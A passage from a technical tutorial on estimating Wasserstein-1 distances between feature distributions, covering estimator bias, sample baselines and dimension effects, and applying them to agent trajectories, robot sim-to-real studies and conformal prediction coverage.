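7. Do the same with two non-overlapping samples from a single group, to measure the sampling noise.

Zhang and colleagues follow this procedure for their written-out puzzle searches. They take a pool of 20,000 searches from each group of 500,000, draw $N=2{,}000$ from the pool for each calculation, and repeat this ten times.

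Because all the weights are equal, some optimal plan pairs each source point with exactly one target point. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat W_1 = \min_\sigma \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \|u_i - v_{\sigma(i)}\|,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all ways of pairing the two samples. Zhang and colleagues solve the linear programme with the network simplex method in Python Optimal Transport (POT), a free software library. The method starts from any valid plan and keeps rerouting probability around loops of moves as long as this lowers the cost.

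The samples have to be fairly small. The matrix has 4 million entries with 2,000 examples per group, but with all 500,000 it would have 250 billion and take up 2 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The solver's running time also grows roughly with the cube of $N$.

### Standardisation and the unit of distance

Standardisation makes one unit along any coordinate equal to one pooled standard deviation, which keeps the number of node references from dominating the distance between two groups of searches.

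The Lipschitz constant $K$ in the error bound limits how much the risk can change per unit of feature distance, so it must use the same unit as the Wasserstein distance. When there is only one feature, standardising or otherwise rescaling it leaves the bound unchanged, but standardising several features can change the bound a lot.

Suppose a model's risk rises by 2 per unit of backtracking rate and by 0.001 per node reference, and that the standard deviations of these features are 0.1 and 100. In the original units, $K$ is about 2, almost all from the backtracking rate. If every target search has 100 more node references and is otherwise unchanged, the distance is 100 and the bound on the change in risk is 200. In standardised units, $K=\sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx0.22$ and the distance is 1, so the bound is 0.22. The actual change is 0.1, so both bounds are valid, but the one in the original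 units is too loose to be useful.

The choice of data for computing the standard deviations also matters. Standardising each group separately would remove every difference in mean and spread between them. Pooling only the two groups being compared can make a small gap indistinguishable from a large one, and telling them apart was a main reason for using the Wasserstein-1 distance. For example, if every value is 0 in one group and $h$ in another group of the same size, the pooled standard deviation is $h/2$, so the standardised distance is 2 whether $h$ is 0.1 or 10.

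Zhang and colleagues compute the means and standard deviations once, on all their groups of searches together, so that the distances between all pairs are in the same units. Adding another group to the pool would change these units. To compare new targets with old ones, we need to reuse the original means and standard deviations.

### Why the estimate is too high

Two samples from the same distribution usually have a positive estimated distance. Suppose the only feature is the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The distance between two samples is the absolute difference between their proportions of heads. It averages about 0.056 for samples of 100 tosses and 0.0056 for samples of 10,000. Averaging over many pairs of samples doesn't bring the estimate to zero, because a distance is never negative.

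When the two distributions differ, the estimate is also either too high or exactly right on average. Let $g$ be a 1-Lipschitz score that attains the maximum in the dual formula for the true distributions. The dual formula for the samples also allows $g$, so $\widehat W_1$ is at least the difference between the sample means of $g$. This difference equals $W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T)$ on average, so the average of $\widehat W_1$ can't be lower.

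The within-group baseline limits how much too high it can be. Let $b_S$ be the average estimated distance between two samples of $N$ examples from the source, and let $b_T$ be the same for the target. Then

$$W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\widehat W_1] \;\le\; W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) + b_S + b_T.$$

The upper limit comes from the triangle inequality, which adds the distance from each sample to its own distribution. The average of this distance is at most the baseline, because replacing the distribution with a second sample cannot lower it, by the same argument as before.

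For example, Zhang and colleagues compare searches that explore a puzzle level by level (BFS) with searches that follow one branch down before backtracking (DFS). The estimated distance between the two is $2.97\pm0.05$, and the baselines are $0.19\pm0.06$ for BFS and $0.28\pm0.05$ for DFS. If we ignore the uncertainty in these averages, the true distance is between about 2.50 and 2.97 in standardised units.

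Subtracting the baseline from the estimate can overcorrect. With a single feature, if every source value lies below every target value, the estimate is the difference between the two sample means. This difference is correct on average, so subtracting the baseline would make the estimate too low.

The small standard deviation of 0.05 doesn't mean the estimate is close to the true distance. Replacing one of the $N$ examples changes $\widehat W_1$ by at most the diameter of the feature space divided by $N$. Estimates from different large samples therefore tend to agree, even if they are all too high by a similar amount.

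### The ratio to the baseline

To judge whether a distance is large compared with the noise, Zhang and colleagues divide the mean distance between two groups by the larger of the two baselines:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } \widehat W_1 \text{ between the groups}}{\max(b_S,b_T)}.$$

For BFS and DFS, $R=2.97/0.28\approx10.6$. Zhang and colleagues also report a distance of 16 times the baseline, but for that figure they divide by the smaller BFS baseline.

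If both groups come from the same distribution, $R$ should be close to 1. In their experiments on agents and robots, Zhang and colleagues call two groups separated if $R$ is at least 3 and the standard deviation of the distance across repeated samples is at most 10% of its mean. The threshold of 3 is a convention, not a significance test. To test for significance, we can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

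$R$ has no units, but it depends on sample size because larger samples reduce the baseline. If two distributions differ at all, $R$ grows without limit as the samples grow, so we should only compare values of $R$ from samples of similar size. The baseline is also larger for groups that vary more internally, so the same distance gives a lower $R$ for those groups.

### How quickly the error shrinks

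The sampling error depends strongly on the number of dimensions. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2015) bounds the average distance between a distribution and a sample of $n$ points from it. For bounded features in $d>2$ dimensions, this distance is at most a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. In one dimension the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and in two dimensions it is the same up to a logarithmic factor.

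The rate $n^{-1/d}$ arises because many points are needed to fill a high-dimensional space. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on the unit cube. Balls of radius $r$ around the $n$ sample points have a total volume proportional to $n r^d$, so $r$ must be at least of order $n^{-1/d}$ for them to cover half of the cube. A typical location in the cube is therefore about this far from the nearest sample point, and any transport plan must move its probability at least as far as that point.

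We need $2^d$ times as many examples to halve an error of order $n^{-1/d}$, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. If we started with 2,000 examples in twelve dimensions, we would need about 8 million to halve the error.

The distance can be easier to estimate than one would expect from the number of coordinates. Weed and Bach (2019), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein distance*, show that the convergence rate depends on the dimension of the set on which the data lie. For example, if 100 coordinates all depend smoothly on three underlying quantities, the rate is the same as for three-dimensional data.

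The search features probably benefit from this. If they were twelve independent normal variables with standard deviation 1, the baseline for 2,000 examples would be above 2, but for BFS it is 0.19. BFS searches vary less than the pooled data, which explains part of the gap, but its size suggests that the features occupy far fewer than twelve dimensions. For instance, three of the rates always add up to 1, and several coordinates grow with the length of the search.

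We can check this for any dataset by doubling the sample size. The baseline should fall by about 29% if the data are effectively two-dimensional, but by only 6% if they are twelve-dimensional.

### Why a finite support rarely helps

If a distribution has a fixed finite support, the error eventually shrinks at the faster rate $n^{-1/2}$, whatever the number of coordinates. Sommerfeld and Munk (2018), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, derive the limiting distribution of the estimate in this case, from which confidence intervals can be computed.

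Everything a computer stores in records of limited size has a finite support, so this might seem to solve the problem. But the constant in front of $n^{-1/2}$ depends on the number of support points. If there are $m$ of them and the diameter is $D$, bounding $W_1$ by $D$ times the total variation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W_1(\hat\nu,\nu)] \le \frac D2\sqrt{\frac mn},$$

where $\hat\nu$ is the distribution of the sample. No distance can exceed $D$, so this bound tells us nothing until $n$ is larger than $m/4$. Twelve coordinates with only ten possible values each allow $10^{12}$ points. If the probability is spread over most of them, a sample of a few thousand will contain hardly any point twice, and its error will behave as it would for a continuous distribution.

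### Adding more coordinates

Adding coordinates never lowers the Wasserstein-1 distance, because the distance between two points cannot shrink when coordinates are added. It also never increases the smallest possible sufficiency residual $\varepsilon$, because the risk function can still use only the old coordinates. The error bound improves only if $2\varepsilon$ falls by more than $K\,W_1$ rises.

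Zhang and colleagues tested both sides of this trade-off by extending their twelve coordinates to 16, 24 and 34. The new coordinates include how often the search revisits nodes, its longest streak of failures and its number of lines. To see whether these coordinates carried useful information, the team trained a classifier to predict from the reference search whether a model would fail on the puzzle. They did this for two trained models, using 50,000 puzzles for one and 3,000 for the other, and evaluated the classifier on puzzles it had not been fitted to.

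| | 12 coordinates | 34 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| BFS baseline | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Distance from BFS to DFS | 2.97 | 5.65 |

The quality of the predictions barely changed, with ROC-AUC staying between 0.927 and 0.929 for both models. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success.

Each standardised coordinate has the same variance, so distances tend to grow with the square root of the number of coordinates. Copying every coordinate once, for example, would multiply both the distance and the baseline by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ without adding any information. The increase from 2.97 to 5.65 therefore doesn't mean that the shift is larger in the larger feature set. Square-root growth from 12 to 34 coordinates would give a factor of about 1.68, and the observed factor was 1.90.

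The noise grew about as fast as the distances on average, so the ratio of the mean baseline to the mean distance between groups stayed at 0.13. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the twelve coordinates were the better choice for this puzzle. However, the classifier is only an indirect test of $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ concerns average risk under the source and the target, not predictions for individual puzzles.

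### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods avoid the cost of the exact linear programme, but most of them compute a somewhat different quantity.

| Method | Work for $N$ examples per group | Relation to the exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact linear programme | About $N^3$ | Exact for the samples, too high on average for the distributions |
| Sinkhorn | $N^2$ per round | Transport cost is never below the exact value for the samples |
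| Debiased Sinkhorn | Three Sinkhorn runs | Zero for identical samples, otherwise may be above or below |
| Sliced distance | $N\log N$ per direction | Never above the exact value |
| Neural critic | Depends on the length of training | May be above or below |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | $N^2$, with no optimisation | A different measure of shift |

The Sinkhorn method adds a penalty that favours spread-out plans. It minimizes

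$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}M_{ij} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where $P$ is the transport plan and $\lambda>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has the form $P_{ij}=a_i\,e^{-M_{ij}/\lambda}\,b_j$. To find it, the method adjusts the row factors $a_i$ and the column factors $b_j$ in turn until the plan has the right row and column sums. This is fast for a large $\lambda$ and slow for a small one.

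The penalty makes the plan move probability that could have stayed in place. If two identical distributions each have half their probability at 0 and half at 1, the exact distance between them is 0. With $\lambda=1$, the Sinkhorn plan moves 27% of the probability at each point to the other, giving a transport cost of 0.27. The debiased version corrects for this by subtracting half the regularised cost of transporting each sample to itself. The result is then zero for identical samples, but two different samples from the same distribution still generally give a positive value.

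Zhang and colleagues used the debiased version to check their exact results. They divided all distances by the largest one and set $\lambda=0.1$. As in the exact results, the within-group distances were the smallest and the BFS-to-DFS distance was the largest. Without the correction, the bias from the penalty dominated the result at their sample size.

A sliced distance projects the points onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances, which can be computed by sorting. Its sampling error shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. Unlike separate distances for each feature, the sliced distance can detect changes in how features occur together. In the earlier example with source points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and target points (0, 1) and (1, 0), both single-feature distances are zero, but the distance along the diagonal is 0.71.

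Projection never increases a distance, so the sliced distance is at most $W_1$, and often much smaller. If every point moves one unit in the same direction, $W_1$ is 1, but the average sliced distance is 0.24 in 12 dimensions and 0.14 in 34. Replacing $W_1$ with the sliced distance in the error bound could therefore make the bound false.

A neural critic, such as the one Shen and colleagues used for domain adaptation, suits very large datasets because it processes the data in small batches and doesn't need the full distance matrix. The estimate is too low if training doesn't find the best score in the dual formula. It may be too high if the network's slope exceeds 1 somewhere, which a gradient penalty discourages but doesn't prevent. We usually can't tell which error is larger.

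Maximum mean discrepancy also has an estimation error of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. But it bounds the change in risk only if the risk is smooth in the sense defined by the kernel, which is usually a stronger assumption than a finite Lipschitz constant.

### Bounds from a single plan or score

When we know how the source and target were constructed, we can sometimes bound the distance without samples. The average distance between paired points under any coupling is an upper bound on $W_1$, and the difference between the source and target means of any 1-Lipschitz function is a lower bound.

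*A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (Wang, Chang and Wu, 2025) uses couplings to bound the size of three artificial shifts. In one task, a model has to compute the mean of four numbers and the square of that mean. In training, the numbers lie between 0 and 10 and have fractional parts below 0.5. In the test sets, they lie between $i$ and $i+10$ and have fractional parts of at least 0.5, for $i=0,1,\dots,5$.

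Adding $i+0.5$ to each of an example's four numbers turns the training distribution into the test distribution. If we measure the distance between examples by adding up the absolute differences, every example moves $4(i+0.5)$, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is at most $4(i+0.5)$. Wang and colleagues only need this upper bound, but here it is also the exact value, because the sum of the four numbers is a 1-Lipschitz function whose mean rises by exactly $4(i+0.5)$. The distance therefore ranges from 2 for the nearest test set to 22 for the farthest.

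It's easy to make mistakes in such calculations. In another task, three hidden values define a chain of steps, and each step adds the next value to the previous result and then applies a function with slope at most 1. The model's input contains 61 numbers, which are twenty worked examples of three steps each and one new starting number. The test set multiplies all hidden values, which are at most 2 in size, by $1+\delta$ or $1-\delta$. Wang and colleagues bound the change in each input number by $2\delta$, which gives a distance of at most $2\delta\sqrt{61}\approx15.6\delta$. But the changes accumulate along the chain, and can reach $2\delta$, $4\delta$ and $6\delta$ at the three steps. Pairing examples with the same random noise then gives the larger bound

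$$\delta\sqrt{21\times2^2+20\times4^2+20\times6^2}\approx33.5\,\delta.$$

Wang and colleagues' third shift uses new combinations of familiar values. They divide the 64 possible combinations between training and test, and bound the distance by the test set's share of the combinations times 31.24, their estimate of the largest distance between two inputs. If the test set contains 4 of the 64 combinations, the bound is 1.95. But no combination is in both sets, so all of the probability has to move, whatever share of the combinations is in the test set. Each combination is represented by one fixed input vector, and any two different vectors are at least $\sqrt{20}/2\approx2.24$ apart, so the true distance is above their bound.

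The Euclidean distance between the mean feature vectors of source and target is a lower bound on $W_1$, because projection onto the line between the two means is a 1-Lipschitz score. This bound takes almost no time to compute. If it is close to $\widehat W_1$, most of the shift is a change in the average features. If it is much smaller, either the shift mostly involves the spread of the features or how they occur together, or the estimate is largely noise.

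### What the transport plan shows

The linear programme also returns the plan, which contains more information than the distance. For example, a histogram of how far the plan moves probability shows whether the distance comes from small changes to every search or from large changes to a few.

In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2023) simplify the plan to make it easier to read. Their $k$-cluster maps sort the examples into $k$ groups and give each group a single shift. This could show, for example, that easy puzzles barely changed while hard ones now need much deeper searches. Their $k$-sparse maps change only $k$ features. Kulinski and Inouye choose these features by how much their means shift, according to *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025). This can miss a feature whose spread changes while its mean stays the same.

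Naumann and colleagues instead divide the distance itself among the features. They keep the optimal plan fixed and first assign to each pair of points its share of the total, $P_{ij}\,\|u_i-v_j\|$. They then divide each pair's share among the features in proportion to the squared differences between the two points. For $W_1$ with Euclidean distance, the contribution of feature $k$ is

$$C_k = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|u_i-v_j\|\,\frac{(u_{ik}-v_{jk})^2}{\|u_i-v_j\|^2}.$$

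The features' contributions add up to the distance. Suppose half the probability moves by 3 in the first feature and 4 in the second, and the other half moves by 1 in the first feature only. The distance is $(5+1)/2=3$. The first feature contributes $(1.8+1)/2=1.4$ and the second contributes $3.2/2=1.6$.

These contributions also contain sampling noise, so they need their own baselines. We can get those baselines by computing the same contributions for two samples from one group.

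The contributions can also depend on which optimal plan the solver returns. Suppose the source points are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the target points are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The distance is 1, but one optimal plan changes only the first feature and assigns the whole distance to it, while another does the same with the second feature. Each feature has the same distribution in the source and the target, but the two features are equal at every source point and different at every target point.

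## Trajectories of agents and robots

We can measure shift in the same way on any recorded sequence of steps if we can turn each record into a few numbers. Zhang and colleagues did this for logs of robots and of language agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions step by step. They compared groups of tasks, and also ran one model in two agent programs to see how its behaviour and success changed.

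### Comparing 52 pairs of task groups

The groups consist of reference trajectories from humans, models and scripted solvers. There are 3,119 trajectories from simulated homes, 1,483 from simulated science experiments and 1,824 from a mock online shop. The code-agent runs are successful fixes of GitHub issues, 12,467 by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 32,161 by the larger Qwen3-Coder. In the 33,252 robot demonstrations, people steered a robot arm by remote control. In BabyAI, a grid world, a scripted bot solved 4,000 levels for each kind of instruction.

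A parser turned each log into a sequence of events and marked where each level of nesting opened and closed. In a household task, for example, a level opens when the agent picks up an object and closes when it puts the object down. Each domain had its own feature map with 12 to 16 coordinates. These included the maximum and mean nesting depth, counts of each type of step and, in some domains, revisits and failures.

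| Groups compared | Pairs | Separated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Six types of household task | 15 | 9 |
| Household, science and shopping environments | 3 | 3 |
| Human and GPT-4 shoppers | 1 | 1 |
| Two code agents, on shared issues and on all issues | 2 | 2 |
| Seven robot-arm skills | 21 | 9 |
| Five kinds of grid-world instruction | 10 | 9 |
| **Total** | **52** | **33** |

A pair counts as separated if $R$, its distance divided by the larger baseline, is at least 3 and the coefficient of variation of the distance over ten repeated samples is at most 0.10. The largest coefficient was 0.095, so only $R$ affected which pairs counted as separated.

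On average, the estimate exceeds the true distance by at most the sum of the two baselines, and so by at most twice the larger one. If we ignore the uncertainty in the averages, the true distance is therefore at least $1-2/R$ times the estimate. At the threshold of $R=3$, this fraction is one third. For the nine separated grid-world pairs, where $R$ ranges from 10.94 to 28.65, it is at least 82%. At $R=2$ or below, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing.

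The three pairs of environments have an $R$ between 6.26 and 10.60. Differences in length don't explain the overall result, because Zhang and colleagues separated 34 pairs without using totals such as the number of actions.

### Why some different tasks look alike

The smallest $R$ of all, 1.48, is for heating an object compared with cooling one. To heat an object, the household agent has to find it, pick it up, take it to an appliance, use the appliance and put the object where it belongs. Cooling requires the same sequence of subgoals with a different appliance. The feature map ignores object names, so the two groups have nearly the same features. In the only grid-world pair that was not separated ($R = 2.92$), the two tasks also share a sequence of subgoals. One task is to put an object next to another, and the other is to pick up an object and then go to another.

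A low $R$ therefore doesn't mean a model will do equally well on both tasks. An agent that has never learned to use a fridge could fail every cooling task, even though the features barely change.

Another reason many robot skills failed to separate is that demonstrations of a single skill vary widely. This gives baselines of 1.23 to 1.99 in standardised units, compared with at most 0.61 for the three environments. A distance of 4 would give an $R$ of at least 6.6 with the environments' baselines, but only 2.0 with the largest robot baseline. Two skills can therefore differ clearly on average and still not count as separated.

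Sample size also affects $R$. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 trajectories per group, or half of the smaller group if that was less, so samples ranged from 139 to 2,000. The grid-world samples had 2,000 trajectories. The household data average about 520 per task type, which allows samples of only about 260. If the baseline falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, increasing the sample from 260 to 2,000 would reduce the baseline by 40% and, with the distance unchanged, raise an $R$ of 2 to 3.3. Some of the household pairs might therefore pass the threshold with more data.

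### One model in two agent programs

The code-agent pairs in this comparison differ in both the model and the program that runs it, often called a harness. A harness builds the model's prompt, offers it tools and carries out its commands. To isolate the harness's effect, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, in two harnesses. The model worked on 300 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of GitHub issues from Python projects. It had the same sampling settings in both harnesses and at most 100 calls per issue.

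| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One shell tool | Separate tools for shell commands and for viewing and editing files |
| Tool calls per episode | 73.8 | 43.5 |
| Calls that read code, per episode | 50.4 | 17.3 |
| Within-group baseline | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Issues resolved | 1.7% | 6.4% |

The estimated distance between the two sets of episodes is 3.81, so $R=3.81/1.74\approx2.19$. This is below the threshold of 3, so the pair would not have counted as separated in the larger comparison. But on each of the 16 coordinates alone, the distance is between 1.95 and 11.5 times that coordinate's baseline.

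The joint ratio is low partly because each sample had only 150 episodes. For a single normally distributed coordinate in standardised units, two samples of 150 from the same distribution are about 0.15 apart. With 16 coordinates, the distance is small only if the paired episodes match closely on all of them at once. Such matches are rare in a sample this small, so the joint baselines are about ten times as large. Subtracting both baselines from the estimate leaves $3.81-1.48-1.74=0.59$ as a lower limit on the true distance. The programs produce different episodes, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

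Zhang and colleagues found that, of the 299 issues whose reference fix passes the tests, 5 were resolved in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in OpenHands, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.7). Success rose with the shift from mini-SWE-agent's episodes to those of OpenHands, and the opposite shift would lower it. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 3.81 in both directions because it has no sign.

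The model also failed on more than 90% of issues in both programs, so most episodes record failed attempts. A stronger model might show a different distance and a different change in success. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Vats and Golev that also suggests the program matters, since the same coding model's performance and token use differed substantially between programs.

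### Tasks and behaviour

Distances between reference trajectories are meant to describe tasks, while distances between a model's own episodes also reflect its behaviour and its tools. Both programs received the same 300 issues, so the distance between reference trajectories from one fixed solver would have been zero. The distance of 3.81 comes entirely from what happened when the model worked on those issues, including some chance variation between runs.

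For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test the error bound. The bound applies to one fixed system on two distributions of tasks, but here the tasks stayed the same and the system changed.

Distances between a model's own episodes are still useful in practice. A monitor calibrated on an agent's logs from one program will receive shifted inputs if the developer switches to the other, even though the model and the tasks are the same. However, the distance doesn't identify the cause of the shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of an agent's interaction with its environment that can change: the starting states, the observations, the way the policy produces actions, the environment's response and the reward. It treats differences between trajectories as effects of these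 changes. Trajectories can also change because the agent has continued to learn.

Reference trajectories don't fully separate tasks from behaviour either. $R$ was 3.58 for the two code agents on the same 554 issues, all of which both had resolved. It was 4.11 for human and GPT-4 shoppers within a single environment. These distances reflect who solved the tasks and, for the code agents, also which program they used. The grid-world comparison separates tasks from behaviour better because the same bot solved every level.

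### A robotic fish in simulation and in the tank

Neither experiment shows whether models lose more success when the distance is larger. The comparison of 52 pairs didn't measure any model's success, and the experiment with two programs has only one pair. A proper test would run one fixed model on both groups in each of many pairs, then compare the change in success with the distance across pairs.

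Studies of robots have measured distance and performance together, though not in this design. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) used the Wasserstein-1 distance to judge four models of how guppies respond to a neighbour. For each model, they trained a control policy to lead a simulated fish to a goal. They then used the policy to steer a 3D-printed guppy, which a robot under the tank moved with magnets, in 18 trials of 15 minutes each with live fish.

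The feature was the number of goals the fish reached in a trial. The means below follow from the reported totals.

| Model of the fish in training | Mean goals, simulated | Mean goals, live | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for its neighbour | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Repels, aligns or attracts, depending on distance | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Responds to social forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
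| Neural network trained on guppy recordings | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

For the first three policies, the distance is almost equal to the difference between the means, so nearly the whole shift is a drop in the number of goals. For the policy trained with the neural network, the mean rose by only 1.1 goals, but the distance is 7.8, mostly because the live fish varied much more from trial to trial than the simulated ones.

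A large distance went with a large loss of success here, but this was almost inevitable because the feature was success itself. The distances couldn't be computed before the live trials, so they aren't evidence that a distance between tasks can predict failure. The most successful robot also didn't have the smallest distance. The policy trained with the social-force model led live fish to a total of 378 goals, and the one trained with the neural network led them to 232. Hocke and colleagues explain that they were measuring the realism of each simulation, and a robot can still learn a tactic that works from a crude simulation.

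The experiment included several checks for noise. The distance was at most 1.22 when a policy met the same simulated fish as in training, and between 7.90 and 47.54 when it met a different one. Shuffling the labels of simulated and live trials gave $p<0.01$ for all four policies. Comparing nine other features, such as the speed of the fish and its distance from the wall, gave the same average ranking, but some single features reversed it. For example, the crudest model did well on changes in the distance between robot and fish because its policy moved quickly to the goal and waited there, which happened to produce similar changes.

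Engineers can also minimise the distance to make a simulator more realistic. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) compares simulated and real runs of a four-legged robot by their joint positions, joint velocities and actions. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) computes a separate one-dimensional distance for each joint and averages them. This takes little compute but, like any set of single-feature distances, can miss a change in how the joints move together, such as two legs that swing in step instead of alternating. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that train for robustness by considering every version of the environment's dynamics within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original.

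### Learned features of robot arms

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms and measured success separately from the features. They trained policies for three tasks, including hanging up a mug, on 50 human demonstrations from the target environment and about 3,000 synthetic ones from a simulator. The target environment was either a real robot or a second simulator. They varied the weight of the target data in training and computed a Wasserstein distance between each policy's learned features for 1,024 examples from each environment. They don't state the order of the distance.

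In most settings, policies with a smaller distance had higher success rates, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. When the two environments looked similar and differed mainly in physical properties such as mass and friction, the correlation could be negative. Lei and colleagues suggest that a policy needs to tell the environments apart to adapt its actions. If its features are the same in both, it may choose an action that suits the wrong one.

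These correlations compare different policies on the same pair of environments, so the feature map changes from one point to the next. They don't show that one fixed policy does worse on more distant tasks. The weight of the target data may have affected the distance and the success rate separately. Lei and colleagues also normalised the features within each environment, which can hide part of the shift.

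They tested the causal link by changing the training. Adding an objective that pushed the features of two simulated environments apart lowered average success from 52% to 47%. On real robots, using a transport penalty to pull the features together made almost no overall difference. Across three tasks and three data weights, the robots succeeded in 105 of 270 trials with the penalty and 104 of 270 without it.

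### Distance and dataset size in traffic forecasting

Li and colleagues tried to relate distances between tasks to the results of learning. They trained traffic forecasting models on four road layouts in all 24 possible orders, using four algorithms and three runs of each combination, for 288 runs in total. They summarised each order by subtracting the Wasserstein-1 distance between its first two tasks from the distance between its last two, then halving the result.

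This summary was associated with forecasting error, but task order is a simpler explanation. Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in error on the current task and in how later training affected earlier tasks. The choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of that effect. Urban merges had the smallest dataset, and the forecasters could not learn them without first training on another task.

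Urban merges also had unusual speeds. No matter how we split the four layouts into two pairs, the pair with urban merges has the larger distance. The summary is therefore negative exactly when urban merges come first or second, and it mostly shows where the smallest dataset appears in the order. The Wasserstein-1 distance gives every dataset a total weight of 1, so it doesn't measure how many examples a task has. With only four tasks and six distances, the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of dataset size.

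## Calibration scores, learned embeddings and model outputs

The features can be numbers that a trained model already produces, rather than hand-designed coordinates. Examples include the model's error on a labelled example, the values that one of its inner layers computes, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a model $f$ forecasts traffic speeds, and we want ranges that contain the true speed 80% of the time. We take 99 labelled examples held out from training, called the calibration set, and compute the score $s(x,y)=|f(x)-y|$ for each. Let $\tau$ be the 80th smallest of these scores, say 6 km/h. When the model forecasts 50 km/h, the range is 44 to 56 km/h.

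If a new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the old and new scores together, so it is at most $\tau$ with probability 80/100, ignoring ties. By the same argument, with $n$ calibration examples and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the true coverage is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

The argument fails under distribution shift. If the forecasts are worse on new roads, perhaps only 65% of the correct speeds fall inside the range. The coverage gap is then 15 percentage points. In terms of the cumulative distribution functions of the scores, it is

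$$\text{coverage gap} = |F_S(\tau)-F_T(\tau)|.$$

*Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds this gap by the Wasserstein-1 distance between the source and target scores. The feature map is the score itself, so every labelled example becomes a single number.

### From the score distance to the coverage gap

The bound $K\,W_1+2\varepsilon$ is no use for this feature map. Whether an answer falls outside the range depends only on its score, so $\varepsilon=0$. But this loss jumps from 0 to 1 at $\tau$, which makes $K$ infinite. Xu and colleagues instead assume that the source scores have a density of at most $L$, so that they can't pile up around $\tau$. Then

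$$\text{coverage gap} \le \sqrt{2L\,W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T)}.$$

This follows because $W_1$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Suppose $F_S$ is higher than $F_T$ by $g$ at $\tau$. Moving left from $\tau$, $F_S$ falls by at most $L$ per unit, and $F_T$ doesn't rise. The region between the curves therefore contains a triangle of height $g$ and width $g/L$, so $W_1\ge g^2/(2L)$. If $F_T$ is the higher curve, the triangle lies to the right of $\tau$ instead.

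The square root makes the bound weak for small distances. If at most 10% of forecast errors fall in any band 1 km/h wide, $L$ is 0.1. A distance of 0.2 km/h then allows a gap of $\sqrt{2\times0.1\times0.2}=0.2$, or 20 percentage points. The average gap over all coverage levels is at most $L\,W_1$, which is only 2 points in this example. This bound holds because $\tau$ has the same distribution as the source scores when we choose the level at random, so the average gap is the area between the curves weighted by the source density.

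Earlier work bounded the coverage gap by total variation. Xu and colleagues object that total variation ignores where the two distributions differ. In their example, the source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top 5% of scores move down by 0.05 in one target distribution, and the top 4% move to the bottom of the range in another.

| | Top 5% moves slightly | Top 4% moves to the bottom |
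|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.0025 | 0.0384 |
| Coverage gap at the 80% level | 0 | 0.04 |
| Largest gap at any level | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Square-root bound | 0.071 | 0.277 |

The Wasserstein-1 distance correctly shows that the second target disturbs coverage at most levels, while the first affects only the highest ones. When the scores are evenly spread, the distance equals the average gap. But for a guarantee at a single level, total variation gives the better bound in both columns.

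### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

Scores can change because the inputs change or because the correct answers change. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues introduce an intermediate distribution, $\nu_M$. It contains the scores that the model would get on target inputs if the source labelling rule still applied. The triangle inequality gives

$$W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) \le W_1(\nu_S,\nu_M) + W_1(\nu_M,\nu_T).$$

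The distance between $\nu_S$ and $\nu_M$ measures covariate shift because only the inputs change, and the distance between $\nu_M$ and $\nu_T$ measures concept shift because only the labelling rule changes.

For example, suppose half of the source examples come from quiet roads, where the forecast is off by 1 km/h, and half from busy roads, where it is off by 5. In the target, three quarters come from busy roads. The correct speeds for the same inputs may also change, in one of two ways:

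| Change in the correct speeds | Covariate part | Concept part | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on quiet roads rises from 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Error on busy roads falls from 5 to 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
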